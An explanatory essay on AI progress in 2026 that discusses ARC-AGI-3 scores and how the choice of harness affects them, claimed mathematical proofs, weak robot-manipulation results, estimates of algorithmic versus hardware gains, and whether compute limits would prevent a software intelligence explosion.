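ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well a system copes with something new. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal moves, but the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with ordinary people playing for the first time. When the test came out in March 2026, the best verified score was 0.51%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

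OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has two official ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they come from different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses old material when the record gets long.

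The 99.9% came from a lower reasoning setting than the 62.7%. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the first harness and 98.6% with the second. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. The model was the same in both tests, so the gain came from letting it keep more of its earlier work. This is good evidence that memory matters, but the memory here is a record kept by software, and the model would make the same moves wherever the hardware stored it.

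Both scoring methods are reasonable. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI had objected to this approach in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol got a low score, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score was 7.8% and that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that it excluded company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, but it now reports both kinds of result.

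Zeng and colleagues got an even larger gain from software. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way on the public games, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's test. The team reported the higher score itself. It also reran the games with poor results, using a higher setting, and kept the better result for each, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it was.

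Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives newer scores from the results that the foundation published on 4 December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The systems have also produced claimed proofs of long-standing mathematical conjectures. On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture about which expressions computers can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independent computer checks, but that no thorough review by human mathematicians had been made public. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of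 the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

The same models are much less impressive at handling objects. In a November test by the company Artificial Analysis, nine of them wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine steered it perfectly through a warehouse and that GPT-6.2 Astra played a toy piano with it. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes. Specialised systems do better at narrower jobs. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

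### Is this general intelligence?

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra, at its maximum setting in the adapter, used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they are far less open-ended than real life. ARC Prize is planning a fourth test, on inventing new ideas.

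OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which these games don't measure. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the newer Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than the older one on an updated version of that test, but OpenAI ran the test itself.

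Some people who use the models also have doubts. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wanted.

The objection that leading models can reason only in areas their knowledge covers now looks weaker. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reached that conclusion in January 2026, but eight months later Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. The games' public examples may have helped developers prepare for this kind of test, but a system that could only repeat what it knew would not do so well on the unpublished games.

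These systems come much closer to general intelligence, as defined here, than any brain simulation or neuromorphic machine. They learn and perform well across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks on a screen, but do much worse at many physical ones. A sceptic could reasonably decline to call them generally intelligent until they can do physical tasks such as laundry. They developed their abilities on clocked chips with separate memory, so those abilities required neither clockless hardware nor memory beside the processor.

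The brain still uses far less energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a person's brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, while Astra's runs through the test cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. This is a good reason to want more brain-like hardware, but it concerns only how much the ability costs.

### How much came from better methods?

GPUs and AI methods improved at the same time, so the growth in AI ability doesn't show the effect of hardware alone. Researchers separate the two effects by comparing how much computing each method needs to reach the same result. If a new method needs a tenth as much as an old one, its compute-equivalent gain is 10.

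Estimates of this gain vary widely. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the computing needed to match AlexNet at recognising images had fallen 44-fold in seven years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates a gain of about 22,000-fold for language models between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill argued in 2025 that this was perhaps ten times too high, because models with better methods also tended to use more computing.

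| Estimate | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 44 times | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 22,000 times | 2.8 times, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, language, large training runs | 3,360 times | 2.1 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, language, small training runs | About 20 times | About 1.3 times |

To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and removed improvements made since 2017, such as better ways of representing a token's position. Most of these had reduced the computing needed by less than half. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network, but the measured figure was 7.9.

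The gain from switching to transformers was larger in bigger training runs. To reach a modest level of accuracy, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a modern transformer, but to reach a higher one it needed 29 times as much. This happens when one network's error falls faster as computing grows. If C is the amount of computing, the avoidable part of the error is roughly

A × C^(−α),

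where A and α depend on the method. Suppose α is 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one. The new method's advantage then grows as C^(1 − 0.08/0.10), or C^0.2. A million times more computing makes the advantage about 16 times larger, although neither method has changed.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the measured trends to the computing budgets of 2023. They estimated that moving from LSTMs to early transformers had reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352. Better balancing network size against the amount of training text contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed about 2.6. Because these gains multiply, the team measured each one's share on a logarithmic scale, which gives the transformer 72% of the total. Ho and colleagues had estimated its share at only about 20%.

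The 72% is uncertain because it rests on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling tests had 29 million weights, and training it on 20 tokens per weight would take about 10^17 operations. A leading training run in 2023 used more than 100,000 times as many, so small errors in α would change the result a lot.

These tests also bear on Hooker's argument because they compare networks by the number of operations, so running faster on a GPU gives a network no advantage. The transformer still won easily, which suggests that its success wasn't due only to hardware that suited it. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and found little reason to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap, so the hardware lottery could still have some effect on their results.

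They did no experiments on data, though data clearly matter. They cite a larger-scale comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the creators of one carefully filtered collection claimed a tenfold gain. More basically, the models learn from what people have written, and the same network trained on random characters would learn nothing useful on any hardware.

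Hardware growth was still essential to progress so far. Over roughly a decade, the computing used in training grew about ten-million-fold. Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, would account for only about a 32-fold increase. Most of the rest must have come from using more chips, designing them for this work and running them for longer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements in methods and data together are worth less than a 100-fold increase in computing for a very small training run. Today's methods, run on 2012 hardware budgets, would therefore fall far short of today's models.

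Brian expected this growth to become hard to sustain, citing an estimate that training a model with 10 trillion weights would cost about $30 billion. He concluded that AI progress was slowing or close to it, and gave AGI less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2043. Costs did rise steeply, but the results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a slowdown that had already begun.

### Can better methods replace more hardware?

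If AI systems could do AI research, they might improve their own methods quickly without any new chips. The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take computing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection using a standard formula from economics. Let L be the amount of research effort, K the computing available for experiments and Y the speed of progress. Then

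Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, even unlimited research effort can't raise Y above (½)^(1/ρ).

In an objection quoted by Forethought, the research group Epoch used the example of American manufacturing, where one estimate of ρ is about −0.4. That value would limit progress to about six times its present speed. If ρ is −0.2, the limit is 32 times, and if ρ is 0 there is no limit.

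Forethought doubts that we can learn much about AI research from factories. The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while AI could increase research effort many thousands of times. Factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. As methods become more efficient, the same computers can run more experiments. Forethought also points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing, so researchers can now run fewer experiments near that size, but this has not slowed progress.

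The paper estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which it defines as a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute in under a year, without extra hardware. It describes the analysis as a rough research note, and the wide range seems appropriate.

Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken the argument from past progress. If most of the gains came from using transformers in ever larger runs, progress could have looked steady even if researchers were finding few important new methods. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a method that excels at large scale may look ordinary in a small test, or even perform worse than the existing one. In that case, researchers need more hardware to recognise a good idea as well as to benefit from it.

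But Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments are partly evidence for the other side. They detected the transformer's growing advantage using networks with fewer than 30 million weights, tiny by current standards. So researchers may be able to spot a method that improves with scale by measuring the trend across several small networks. Gundlach and colleagues had the advantage of already knowing which method had won, though, and an unknown one might be much harder to pick out.

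Results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, show that good methods can achieve a lot on modest hardware. The winning score in the foundation's contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winning team's announcement, says its system used open-source AI and ran without internet access, so it couldn't use a giant model in a data centre. Faisal also reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

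But the small network was built for one kind of puzzle, and open-source models usually take a lot of computing to train before anyone can adapt them. Nobody has reported a small system, trained from scratch on modest hardware, that can do nearly as wide a range of tasks as the leading models. Even the software explosion that Forethought considers would start with a large stock of chips and AI systems already good enough to do AI research.
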